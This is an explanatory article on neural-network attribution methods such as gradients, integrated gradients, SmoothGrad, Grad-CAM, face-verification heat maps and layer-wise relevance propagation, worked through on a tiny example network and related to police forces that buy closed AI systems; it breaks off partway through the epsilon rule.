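# Back-propagation attribution for neural networks, and what it means for police who buy closed systems

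## What does it mean to trace a network's output back to its input?

Back-propagation attribution is a family of methods for explaining single outputs of a neural network, the kind of model behind most current image recognition, face matching and text generation. These methods start from an output, such as the score a network gives to "handgun" for a photograph, and work backwards through the network's layers to the input. They give every part of the input, such as each pixel or word, a score called an attribution for how much it contributed to that output. People usually view attributions as a heat map, in which colours over the image or text represent high and low scores.

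A police force that stops someone because of a software match may have to explain the match to that person, a supervisor or a court, and in Europe the law sometimes requires this. Tracing the match back to the input could help, but the methods normally need the numbers inside the network. Forces often buy from closed vendors, which sell the use of a model without giving the buyer those numbers. A network small enough to work through by hand makes it easier to see what such a buyer is missing.

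### A network with two inputs

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed series of calculations. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. For a text, they are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The calculations are done by layers of units, and the last layer produces the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights are the network's parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. After training, they stay the same whatever the input.

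The network below has two inputs, x1 and x2, two units in the middle and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a step like this, the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so stacking them would achieve nothing.

For the input (3, 1), where x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the first unit computes 2·3 + 1 = 7, which is positive, so h1 = 7. The second computes 3 − 1 = 2, which is also positive, so h2 = 2. The output is y = 7 − 2 = 5. This calculation from input to output is called a forward pass. The 7 and the 2 are activations, the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input, and the 5 is the output score. A network that sorts pictures into categories has one output score per category.

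For the input (1, 3), the first unit gives 2·1 + 3 = 5. The second computes 1 − 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The output is again 5, but this time the second unit is switched off, and someone who sees only the two outputs could not tell.

An attribution for the input (3, 1) consists of two numbers, one for x1 and one for x2, measuring how much each contributed to the 5. It isn't obvious what these numbers should be, because each input affects both units. x1 raises the first unit, which raises y, and also the second, which lowers y. x2 raises the first unit but, because of its minus sign, lowers the second. Attribution methods differ in the rule they use to divide the credit. Under any rule, an attribution applies to only one output on one input, so (1, 3) needs its own even though its score is the same.

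### Why a correct answer is not enough

In real networks, dividing credit among the inputs matters because a model can be right for bad reasons. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, separates the "What" of a problem, predicting the right output from the input, from the "How", which includes the cues that the prediction rests on. In its example of a model that recognises cars, the body of the car is a valid cue and a highway in the background is a spurious one. If nearly every car in the training pictures stands on a highway, nothing in ordinary training stops the model from relying on the highway. Its accuracy will look excellent on similar pictures but can collapse when the cars are somewhere else.

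Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, describe what this could look like in police work. They belong to the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency. A detector of deepfakes (AI-made fake images) might separate fakes from real pictures by image size and file format, because the fakes in its training data had different sizes and formats. They also show a photograph of a hand holding a banana like a pistol, which a model classified as a handgun. The heat map is warmest over the finger that appears to pull a trigger. Another pair of heat maps compares two pistol classifiers. The older model's map is warm over the background of the picture, while the newer model's is warm over the gun's slide and the trigger finger.

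Zocholl and colleagues caution that, in all these illustrations, a heat map's appearance depends on the explanation method as well as the model. If the warm colours fall on something meaningless, the model, the method or both may be at fault.

### Four kinds of explanation

The same article distinguishes four ways of making an AI system understandable. One is to use an interpretable model from the start, such as a small decision tree whose steps a trained person can follow from input to output. Such models are less accurate on hard tasks. Zocholl and colleagues consider decision trees no real alternative to neural networks for noisy data with very many input values, such as images.

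Input perturbation tests a model without modifying it. Someone repeatedly changes parts of the input, observes how the output changes, and infers which parts mattered. In the small network, lowering x1 from 3 to 2 while keeping x2 at 1 lowers the output from 5 to 4. This method works on any kind of system, but each change requires another forward pass, and a photograph has many parts to change.

The methods that the article calls output back-propagation use a network's intermediate results to trace its output back to its input. Zocholl and colleagues say these methods need little computation and rely on access to the system's internal parameters.

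The remaining kind is documentation, which covers the training data, the developer's tests and the system's intended purpose. It describes the system in general rather than individual decisions, so a police force could have complete documentation for its face-matching software and still be unable to tell someone why the software matched them.

Zocholl and colleagues see no best method among the four and recommend combining them. But a police force that has already bought a neural network can no longer choose an interpretable model, and documentation does not explain individual outputs, so the force is left with perturbation and back-propagation. Back-propagation is fast, but it requires access to the network's internals, which the vendor of a closed system does not share. A force without that access can still use perturbation, which is slow but only requires the ability to run the model.

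### One gun, four heat maps

Two attribution methods may give different answers about the same output. The Europol article illustrates this problem by applying four methods to one model, one output and one image of a hand holding a gun. Guided back-propagation and SquareGRAD are back-propagation methods. RISE and Occlusion are perturbation methods, which feed the model altered copies of the image.

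The four heat maps differ clearly, both between the two families of methods and within each family. Guided back-propagation produces red and yellow spots along the outline of the hand, mostly at the fingers, while SquareGRAD concentrates its colours on the grip of the gun. The RISE map is a smooth blur, brightest near the fingers, and the Occlusion map is a patchwork of blocks, also strongest around the fingers.

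Both maps highlight roughly the same region, where hand and weapon meet. But an investigator would want to know whether the model responded to the gun or to the hand, and a map of the hand's outline suggests a different answer from a map of the grip. This matters because a model that relies on the shape of a gripping hand will also raise the alarm when someone holds a banana.

The finding rests on a single image, and Zocholl and colleagues themselves call it "anecdotal". They don't measure how far apart the four maps are. No independent record exists of what the model really used, so nobody can tell which map is correct. One case is still enough to refute the idea that a model's output has a single explanation that any competent method will find. It doesn't show how often methods disagree, or whether they disagree because some are wrong or because they measure different things.

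### What police systems show their users

Heat maps of this sort are a research product. What officers have in front of them is usually something else.

Face matching is the most familiar case. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes three steps in a 2026 briefing. The software finds a face in an image, turns it into a numerical template, and compares that template with others in a database to produce a similarity score. The software ignores scores below a threshold, a number between 0 and 1 that the user can adjust. British forces mainly use software from private companies, including NEC, Cognitec and Idemia.

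In a retrospective search, which starts from a still image after an incident, the operator gets a ranked list of the most similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software used in the UK's Police National Database, assumed lists of up to 200 candidates, though real ones may be shorter. Typically more than one officer then judges the candidates. The display is simpler in live use. Jessup's BBC report, *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, describes a London deployment with a watchlist of 16,000 names. In a test match, an officer's phone showed Jessup's passport-style photograph beside the face the camera had just captured.

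The laboratory's test also shows the limits of accuracy figures. When the person searched for was in the database, the correct face ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person was absent and the threshold was 0.8, the software returned a candidate above the threshold in 5.5% of searches for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for White subjects. In the Tübingen textbook's terms, these are findings about the "What", since they establish a large difference between groups without identifying the image features that produce it. An attribution would address the question of which features are responsible. For a face match, it would have to start from the similarity score between two templates, because the software assigns no category such as "handgun".

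Weapon detectors watch camera feeds for visible guns. ZeroEyes, an American company, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its alerts give the camera's location, the time and an image with a box drawn round the object. Company staff check each detection before it goes to the police. The box is part of the output and marks where the system has located a weapon, but it doesn't explain why the system detected one. If the system mistook a banana for a gun because of the position of the holder's trigger finger, a box round the banana would not show that.

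Report-drafting tools produce text. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a product that turns the transcript of a recording, normally from a body camera, into a draft police report. The officer sees the draft beside the recording and transcript, with bracketed gaps where the audio lacked a necessary fact. The officer must sign an acknowledgement before using the text. Forces can also have the software insert absurd errors to check that officers read the drafts; one of Axon's examples is a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The digital-rights group EFF reported in 2025 that a variant of ChatGPT writes the drafts from the audio alone.

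The transcript lets an officer check a sentence against what people said. An attribution would score how much each word in the recording contributed to that sentence, which the transcript does not do. Working out those scores later would require the exact text the model produced, and Axon's setting for saving the original draft is off by default.

### Three levels of access

Whether anyone could add attributions to such displays depends on how much of the model they can access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outsiders who test AI companies' most advanced models, and the definitions also apply to police software.

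With black-box access, a person can only submit inputs and see outputs. In the small network, they would see that (3, 1) produces 5. Grey-box access adds some intermediate values, perhaps the activations 7 and 2. In a large model, these might be log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the network uses to represent a word or an image. A face template is an embedding, so a police force whose software exports its templates would have limited grey-box access.

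White-box access covers the activations, the weights (2, 1, 1 and −1 in the middle units) and the gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each input value changes slightly. The company need not hand over a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues point to arrangements in which a tester runs some white-box tools through a controlled interface while the company keeps the parameters.

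"Grey-box" has a second meaning that matters for police. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write for people who investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong. Their grey-box investigator has the system's logs, prompts and configuration, but no access to the model's internals. They call this the most common position in practice, and typical for an organisation that deploys another company's model.

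If a police force keeps thorough records of its face searches, its system is therefore grey-box in their sense but black-box in the sense of Charnock and colleagues. Those records help a great deal in reconstructing who searched for whom, and when. But the stricter sense matters for back-propagation, because a log doesn't contain the 7 and the 2, however many times it records that (3, 1) went in and 5 came out.

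## How do gradient methods work out which inputs mattered?

A gradient method measures how fast a network's output changes when one input value changes slightly and the others stay the same. In the small network, moving x1 from 3 to 3.01 while x2 stays at 1 moves the output from 5 to 5.01. Repeating this for each of the hundreds of thousands of values in a photograph would be slow. Someone with access to the weights and activations can instead use the chain rule of calculus to compute all the rates of change in one backward pass through the layers.

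### Backwards through the small network

The network computes h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and outputs y = h1 − h2. For the input (3, 1), h1 is 7 and h2 is 2.

The backward pass starts at the output. A small increase in h1 raises y by the same amount, so h1 receives a signal of 1. A small increase in h2 lowers y by the same amount, so h2 receives a signal of −1.

Each signal then reaches a ReLU, which acts as a gate. The gate is open if the number going in is positive, so a small change to that number comes out at full size, and closed if the number is negative, so a small change makes no difference. For (3, 1), both gates are open and both signals get through.

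The last step multiplies each signal by the weights on the unit's inputs and adds up the results for each input:

∂y/∂x1 = 1·2 + (−1)·1 = 1

∂y/∂x2 = 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2

The derivative ∂y/∂x1 is the rate at which y changes as x1 changes and x2 stays the same. The gradient at (3, 1) is (1, 2). At (1, 3), the gate at h2 is closed and stops the signal of −1, so the gradient is (2, 1). The output is 5 for both inputs, but the two values in the gradient are swapped.

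Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this out for networks in general. The gradient for an input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes at its gates. Two paths lead from x1 to y. The one through h1 contributes 2·1 = 2 and the one through h2 contributes 1·(−1) = −1, so the gradient is 1. A path with a closed gate contributes zero. Large networks have too many paths to list, but the backward pass merges them at every layer.

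### Sensitivity and contribution

Going by the gradient (1, 2), x2 matters twice as much as x1. But x1 is three times as large as x2 in this input. Multiplying each input by its gradient takes this into account and gives 3·1 = 3 for x1 and 1·2 = 2 for x2, so x1 matters more by this measure. The two products add up to 5, the whole output.

The two rankings are compatible because one measures the effect of a small change in each input and the other measures each input's share of the output. Ancona and colleagues use the example of two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An extra euro adds 1.05 euros to the total if it goes into the first investment and 10 euros if it goes into the second. But if someone has put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 euros to the total and the second 10,000. Hegazy, in *Deep Learning Interpretability*,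 calls the effect of a small change "sensitivity" and uses "attribution" only for a share of the output. Someone who asks why a weapon detector raised an alarm usually wants to know about shares, but a plain gradient gives sensitivities.

The products of gradient and input add up to the output here because the small network contains only weights and ReLUs. Most real networks also add a constant, called a bias, in each unit, so the products generally don't add up to the output.

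### The first saliency maps

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made gradients a standard way of explaining image networks, although it credits earlier work with a similar technique. The paper starts with a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so a pixel with a large weight is important. A deep network is much more complicated, but for images very close to a given one, it behaves almost like a weighted sum, and the gradient gives the weights.

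The saliency map in "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" scores each pixel by the size of its gradient, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. A colour pixel has separate gradients for its red, green and blue values, and the map uses the largest of the three. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of the raw score for a category. Networks usually convert these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so the probability of "handgun" can rise just because the score for "banana" has fallen. A gradient of the probability would therefore mix evidence about both objects.

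They also tried using the maps to locate objects. Their network had learned from 1.2 million images labelled with the object's name but not its position. In a 2013 competition, boxes drawn from the saliency maps missed the object in 46.4% of test images, even with five guesses at the category. The winner, which had learned from positions, missed in 29.9%. So the gradients contained a good deal of information about where objects were, but not enough to locate them precisely.

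If the sign is ignored, the map can no longer separate evidence for a category from evidence against it. Ignoring it can still make sense, because the sign depends on the lighting as much as on the object. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball. If the ball is dark and the background bright, brightening the ball's pixels makes it harder to recognise, so the gradient is negative. For a white ball on a dark background, the gradient is positive.

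### When the output stops rising

A gradient only describes the network's behaviour right next to the actual input, which can be badly misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the ReLU's input is −1, so its gate is closed, and both the gradient and gradient times input are 0. Both methods therefore give x an attribution of zero, which is wrong because x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

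This problem, known as saturation, is common. Many networks squeeze their final score into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024), which estimates gradients from queries alone, uses the sigmoid to illustrate the same failure. The curve's slope at an output of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. A detector's gradients therefore shrink as it becomes most confident, which is when officers are most likely to act on an alert. Computing gradients from the raw score, before the sigmoid is applied, avoids this flattening, but gates inside the network can still be closed.

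### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues solve the problem with a method called integrated gradients, which measures the gradient all the way from a baseline, an input without any evidence, to the actual input. For images, they usually use a black picture as the baseline.

The derivation rests on a basic fact of calculus: adding up the slopes of a function between two points gives its total rise between them. Call the baseline x′ and the actual input x, and move in a straight line from one to the other. After a fraction α of the journey, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). Each input value i moves at a constant speed of xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and its movement changes the output F at a rate of that speed times the gradient. Adding up this effect over the whole journey gives the attribution for input i:

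IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line, so an input's attribution is its difference from the baseline times its average gradient. The inputs' effects together make up the whole change in the output, so the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness.

In the saturation example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

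A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions don't add up to the change in the output, as completeness requires, the calculation used too few points.

The method also works for text, once the network has turned each word into an embedding. It was applied to a model that sorted questions by the kind of answer required. The attributions showed that the model sensibly treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, but also mistakenly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. For a translation system, the method attributed each piece of the output separately to the pieces of the input. A tool that drafts police reports would also need a separate attribution for each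 piece of output, so a draft of several hundred words would require several hundred attributions, each with its own series of backward passes.

### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the attributions completely. In the small network, the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (3, 2) for the input (3, 1), the same as gradient times input, because both gates stay open between the baseline and the input.

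Now take (1, 3) as the baseline, which also has an output of 5. On the path to (3, 1), x1 rises by 2 and x2 falls by 2. The gate at h2 is closed for the first half of the path, where the gradient is (2, 1), and open for the second half, where it is (1, 2). The average gradient is (1.5, 1.5), which gives attributions of 3 for x1 and −3 for x2. They add up to zero because the output is the same at both ends. Both calculations are correct, even though x2 adds 2 to the output under the earlier baseline and subtracts 3 under this one.

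Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no trace of any object. The score alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then reflect the peculiarities of that altered photograph. For object recognition, a black image or an image of random noise meets both conditions. For text, the researchers use embeddings made up entirely of zeros.

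A black baseline has its own drawback, which is that black pixels don't differ from it and so get zero attribution, even if the network relied on them. Smilkov and colleagues point out the same problem with gradient times input, where a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted. Handguns are often black, so the darkest parts of a pistol would stay blank on the map even if the detector relied on them entirely. A white baseline would cause the same problem for the brightest pixels.

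Even with a fixed baseline, there is more than one way to divide the credit. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, x1 and x2, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, a method from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over every possible order, and gives each input ½. Both methods satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they concede that preferring one of these two answers is "somewhat subjective".

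### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps also tend to be speckled with isolated bright pixels, largely because the gates switch abruptly. At (2.01, 2) the small network has a gradient of (1, 2), and at (2, 2.01) it has a gradient of (2, 1), although the inputs are almost identical. A large network has a huge number of these switching points. When Smilkov and colleagues made invisibly small changes to a photograph, the gradient of a single pixel swung sharply, although the network classified the photograph correctly throughout.

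Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, calculates the gradient, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ gradient(x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" proposes averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. It recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. Across 200 images, it found these maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients, but the comparison was made by eye, so the result concerns how the maps look.

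The noise can make a pixel that is already at full brightness brighter than any real pixel. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to these impossible values and puts their share as high as 12.6% in one experiment.

Other methods use the same noisy copies and change only the last step. Suppose four copies give pixel A gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3, and give pixel B a gradient of 2 every time.

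| Calculation | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 2 |
| Average of absolute values | 3 | 2 |
| Average of squares | 9 | 4 |
| Variance | 9 | 0 |
| Square of the average | 0 | 4 |

Smilkov and colleagues define SmoothGrad as the plain average, but Hegazy's program of the same name averages absolute values. VarGrad takes the variance, so it gives pixel B a score of zero even though the output depends steadily on B. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) concludes more generally that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient itself. It measures how much the gradient varies, so every pixel would score zero in a model that is just a weighted sum.

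Europol's comparison of four heat maps includes SquareGrad, also called SmoothGrad-Squared, which has been defined in two different ways. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) square the attributions from noisy copies of an input and then average them. They found that this method and VarGrad picked out informative pixels much better than the plain average did. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) takes the average first and then squares it. A pixel with large positive and negative attributions that cancel out could be the brightest point on the first map and blank on the second, so anyone who relies on a SquareGrad map needs to know which formula produced it.

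### Changing the ReLU rule

Guided back-propagation, another method in the Europol comparison, alters the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it to visualise what image networks had learned. An ordinary backward pass stops a signal at a ReLU whose gate is closed. The guided version also stops every negative signal, so only positive influences reach the input.

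In the small network at (3, 1), h1 receives a signal of 1 and h2 a signal of −1. The guided rule removes the −1, which leaves (2, 1). The true gradient is (1, 2), so the rule reverses the ranking of the two inputs. At (1, 3) the guided result is again (2, 1). Because the method leaves out h2, the unit that lowers the output, it gives the same result at both points, even though the network processes them differently.

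The resulting maps are sharp and attractive, but they can be nearly the same whichever category they are meant to explain. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the guided maps for "cat" and "dog" are almost identical. This is a reason for caution about the guided map of the hand holding a gun. Its coloured spots followed the outline of the hand, but a similar outline might well have appeared for another category.

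### Stopping at a late layer

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to separate the cat from the dog. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image to detect patterns. Each grid produces a feature map, a coarse picture of where its pattern occurs. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and late layers can detect parts of objects.

Grad-CAM runs the backward pass only as far as a late convolutional layer. For each feature map Aᵏ, it averages the gradient of the category score y over all Z cells of the map:

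αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

This average is the map's weight. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

Suppose two feature maps have four cells each. One contains 0, 4, 0, 0 and has a weight of 0.5. The other contains 2, 0, 0, 2 and has a weight of −1. Their weighted sum is −2, 2, 0, −2, and setting the negative numbers to zero leaves 0, 2, 0, 0, which highlights only the second cell.

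The resulting map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretched over the whole photograph. Such a map might distinguish a hand from a face, but perhaps not a trigger finger from a trigger. To get more detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the map by one from guided back-propagation, and the product has the weaknesses of guided back-propagation.

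Stretching the map also assumes that each cell reflects the part of the photograph directly beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this by tracing individual cells back to the pixels that influenced them. The assumption roughly held in a relatively shallow face network, but in deeper ones, cells in the top row drew on the middle of the face. A warm patch over the forehead could therefore come from the eyes or nose.

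### From a match score back to two faces

For a face match, the backward pass starts from the similarity between two embeddings. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the embeddings when one pictures them as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For embeddings u and v:

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products, and |u| is the length of u. To explain the match in terms of the first photograph, one needs the rate at which s changes with u:

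∂s/∂u = (1/|u|) · (v/|v| − s · u/|u|)

The term v/|v| pulls u towards v. The subtracted term removes the part of that pull that would only change u's length, which has no effect on the angle. For u = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the length of u is 5, the similarity is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096).

The chain rule then leads back to each pixel p of the first photograph:

∂s/∂p = Σₖ (∂s/∂uₖ) · (∂uₖ/∂p)

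A police force that can export both templates, u and v, could calculate ∂s/∂u itself if the software uses cosine similarity. The other factor, ∂uₖ/∂p, depends on the weights and activations inside the face network. Someone with access to those can produce the map for one photograph with a single backward pass, which starts at the embedding with the values of ∂s/∂u and treats v as fixed. Swapping u and v gives the map for the other photograph.

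Saturation also affects similarity scores. The size of the gradient is √(1 − s²)/|u|, where s is the similarity and |u| is the length of the embedding, so it shrinks to zero as the similarity approaches 1. When two copies of the same photograph are compared, every pixel has a gradient of zero. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) notes that long embeddings also weaken the gradient, but says that proper training of the model should limit the problem.

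Multiplying the gradient by the embedding does not recover the score either. In the example, 3·0.128 + 4·(−0.096) = 0, and the products cancel for every pair of faces because stretching u never changes the angle between the embeddings. Zhang and Günther treat the embeddings' lengths as constants when calculating the gradient. The gradient in the example then becomes (0.2, 0), and multiplying it by u gives (0.6, 0), which adds up to the similarity of 0.6.

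### Which parts of the face count towards a match?

*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) uses the match threshold in its explanations. The method scales both embeddings to length 1 and multiplies them entry by entry, so that the products uₖ·vₖ add up to the similarity. If the threshold is 0.4 and the embeddings have 512 entries, the products must average about 0.0008 for the similarity to reach the threshold. Entries with products above that level count as arguments for a match, and the rest count as arguments against. Back-propagating the two groups separately produces one map of similar regions and one of dissimilar regions.

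Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, found that this approach gives noisy results. Their method, FGGB, calculates a separate gradient map for each entry of the embedding and scales the maps to the same overall size, so that an important entry still counts even if its gradient is small. It then adds up the maps, weighting each by the entry's contribution to the similarity minus its share of the threshold. This takes one backward calculation per entry, possibly hundreds for one face.

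Zhang and Günther's method, FAME, is a successor that needs no threshold. It changes one of the two photographs in 500 small steps, each time following the gradient in the direction that lowers the similarity. Each step changes a pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. FAME then blurs the accumulated change to produce the heat map. The match depended most on the pixels that changed most, at least along the path these steps followed.

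To test it, they used pairs of photographs in which one shows a face from the front and the other in profile. They removed the most important pixels from one photograph, a tenth at a time, and recorded how often the software still made the correct decision. A good map should make accuracy collapse quickly, which gives a low deletion score. They also started from an empty picture and added the most important pixels first, where a good map should give a high insertion score. With the largest of their three face networks, the average accuracies, in per cent, were:

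| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FAME | 55.82 | 96.24 |
| CorrRISE | 56.31 | 96.07 |
| FGGB | 58.66 | 90.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 85.21 |

Grad-CAM performs poorly here because it averages gradients over all positions in a feature map, but face networks give each position its own weights in the next layer. The average therefore mixes gradients that should be kept separate. FAME also clearly beats FGGB, although Zhang and Günther had to program FGGB themselves because its official code was not public.

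CorrRISE, a perturbation method that covers random parts of the photographs with black squares and needs no access to the network's internals, comes within half a percentage point of FAME on both scores. The test may favour FAME slightly, since FAME looks for the changes that lower the similarity fastest and the deletion score measures much the same thing. On distant surveillance-camera images, which are closer to police work, FAME had the best insertion score of the methods tested but a worse deletion score than CorrRISE and FGGB. All the deletion scores on those images were within about three points of each other.

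The usual speed advantage of gradient methods over perturbation methods has also shrunk. A plain gradient takes one backward pass, but FAME takes 500 rounds, and Zhang and Günther themselves describe it as relatively slow. In their test, the perturbation method CorrRISE used 500 random masks for each pair. Some perturbation methods need more computation than that. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that xFace needs 2,260 forward passes for a single map.

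### Why a rank has no useful gradient

A candidate's rank in a retrospective search is one plus the number of people in the database with a higher score. Suppose the top two candidates score 0.83 and 0.79. Changing a pixel slightly changes both scores slightly, but their order stays the same, so the gradient of the rank is zero for every pixel. If enough changes accumulate for the scores to cross, the first candidate's rank jumps from 1 to 2, and the rank has no gradient at that point. A yes-or-no decision based on a threshold behaves the same way.

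Integrated gradients can't attribute a change in rank to the inputs. Its proof of completeness, the property that attributions add up to the change in output, requires an output that changes continuously, and a rank changes only in jumps. The slope is zero between jumps, so the attributions add up to zero even when the rank has changed.

An explanation of a search result therefore has to start from the scores used to rank the candidates. Back-propagating a candidate's score shows which parts of the face supported the match. To find out why one candidate ranked above another, an analyst can back-propagate the difference between their scores, here 0.04. But a heat map of the photograph cannot show whether the top candidate came first only because the right person was missing from the database.

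## How does relevance propagation differ from taking gradients?

A gradient describes how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Relevance propagation divides the network's actual score among the units that produced it, working back one layer at a time to the input. In the small network at (3, 1), it divides the output of 5.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method, usually shortened to LRP. A unit's relevance is its share of the output score. The main requirement is conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer add up to the output:

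f(x) = Σ R (top layer) = … = Σ R (input)

Conservation alone doesn't determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. Giving the whole 5 to x1 would satisfy it, and so would splitting the 5 in half. Bach and colleagues describe a formula that conserves relevance but always gives every input the same sign as the output. With that formula, if a network classified a picture as a handgun, no pixel could count as evidence against a handgun. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so a heat map depends on which rule someone picks.

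### The basic rule

The simplest rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each unit below contributed. In the forward pass, unit i sends unit j its activation times the weight between them, zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ, and unit j adds up what it receives to get zⱼ. In the backward pass, unit j sends unit i this share of its relevance:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A unit that feeds several units above it adds up the shares from all of them.

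At (3, 1), h1 contributes 7 to the output and h2 contributes −2, so their relevances are:

h1: (7/5)·5 = 7

h2: (−2/5)·5 = −2

The first unit received 6 from x1 and 1 from x2, so its relevance of 7 splits into 6 and 1. The second received 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, which add up to 2. Its relevance of −2 splits into (3/2)·(−2) = −3 for x1 and (−1/2)·(−2) = 1 for x2. The totals are:

x1: 6 − 3 = 3

x2: 1 + 1 = 2

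x2 gets some credit through h2 because it held down a unit that lowers the output.

The result is the same as gradient times input, and a little algebra shows why. Write cⱼ for a unit's relevance divided by its activation. The basic rule then becomes:

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · cⱼ

The chain rule has the same form, but uses the slope of the unit's function instead of aⱼ/zⱼ. For a ReLU, both are 1 when zⱼ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the two calculations agree.

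The two methods give different results for other functions. One common function, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. At an input of 3, its slope is only about 0.01, so very little of the gradient gets through. The ratio of output to input is about 0.33, and relevance propagation still passes down all of the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues point out that their rule doesn't require slopes, so it works even for functions that jump.

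Biases complicate the conservation of relevance. If a unit receives 3 and 1 from the units below and adds a bias of 4, the bias accounts for half the total of 8. Half of the unit's relevance then stays with the bias instead of reaching the input, unless the software divides that half among the units below.

### Why practitioners choose other rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 10.01 and −10, which add up to 0.01. The rule assigns them relevances of 1,001 and −1,000. These still add up to 1, but they are so large that everything else would be hard to see on a heat map.

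The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

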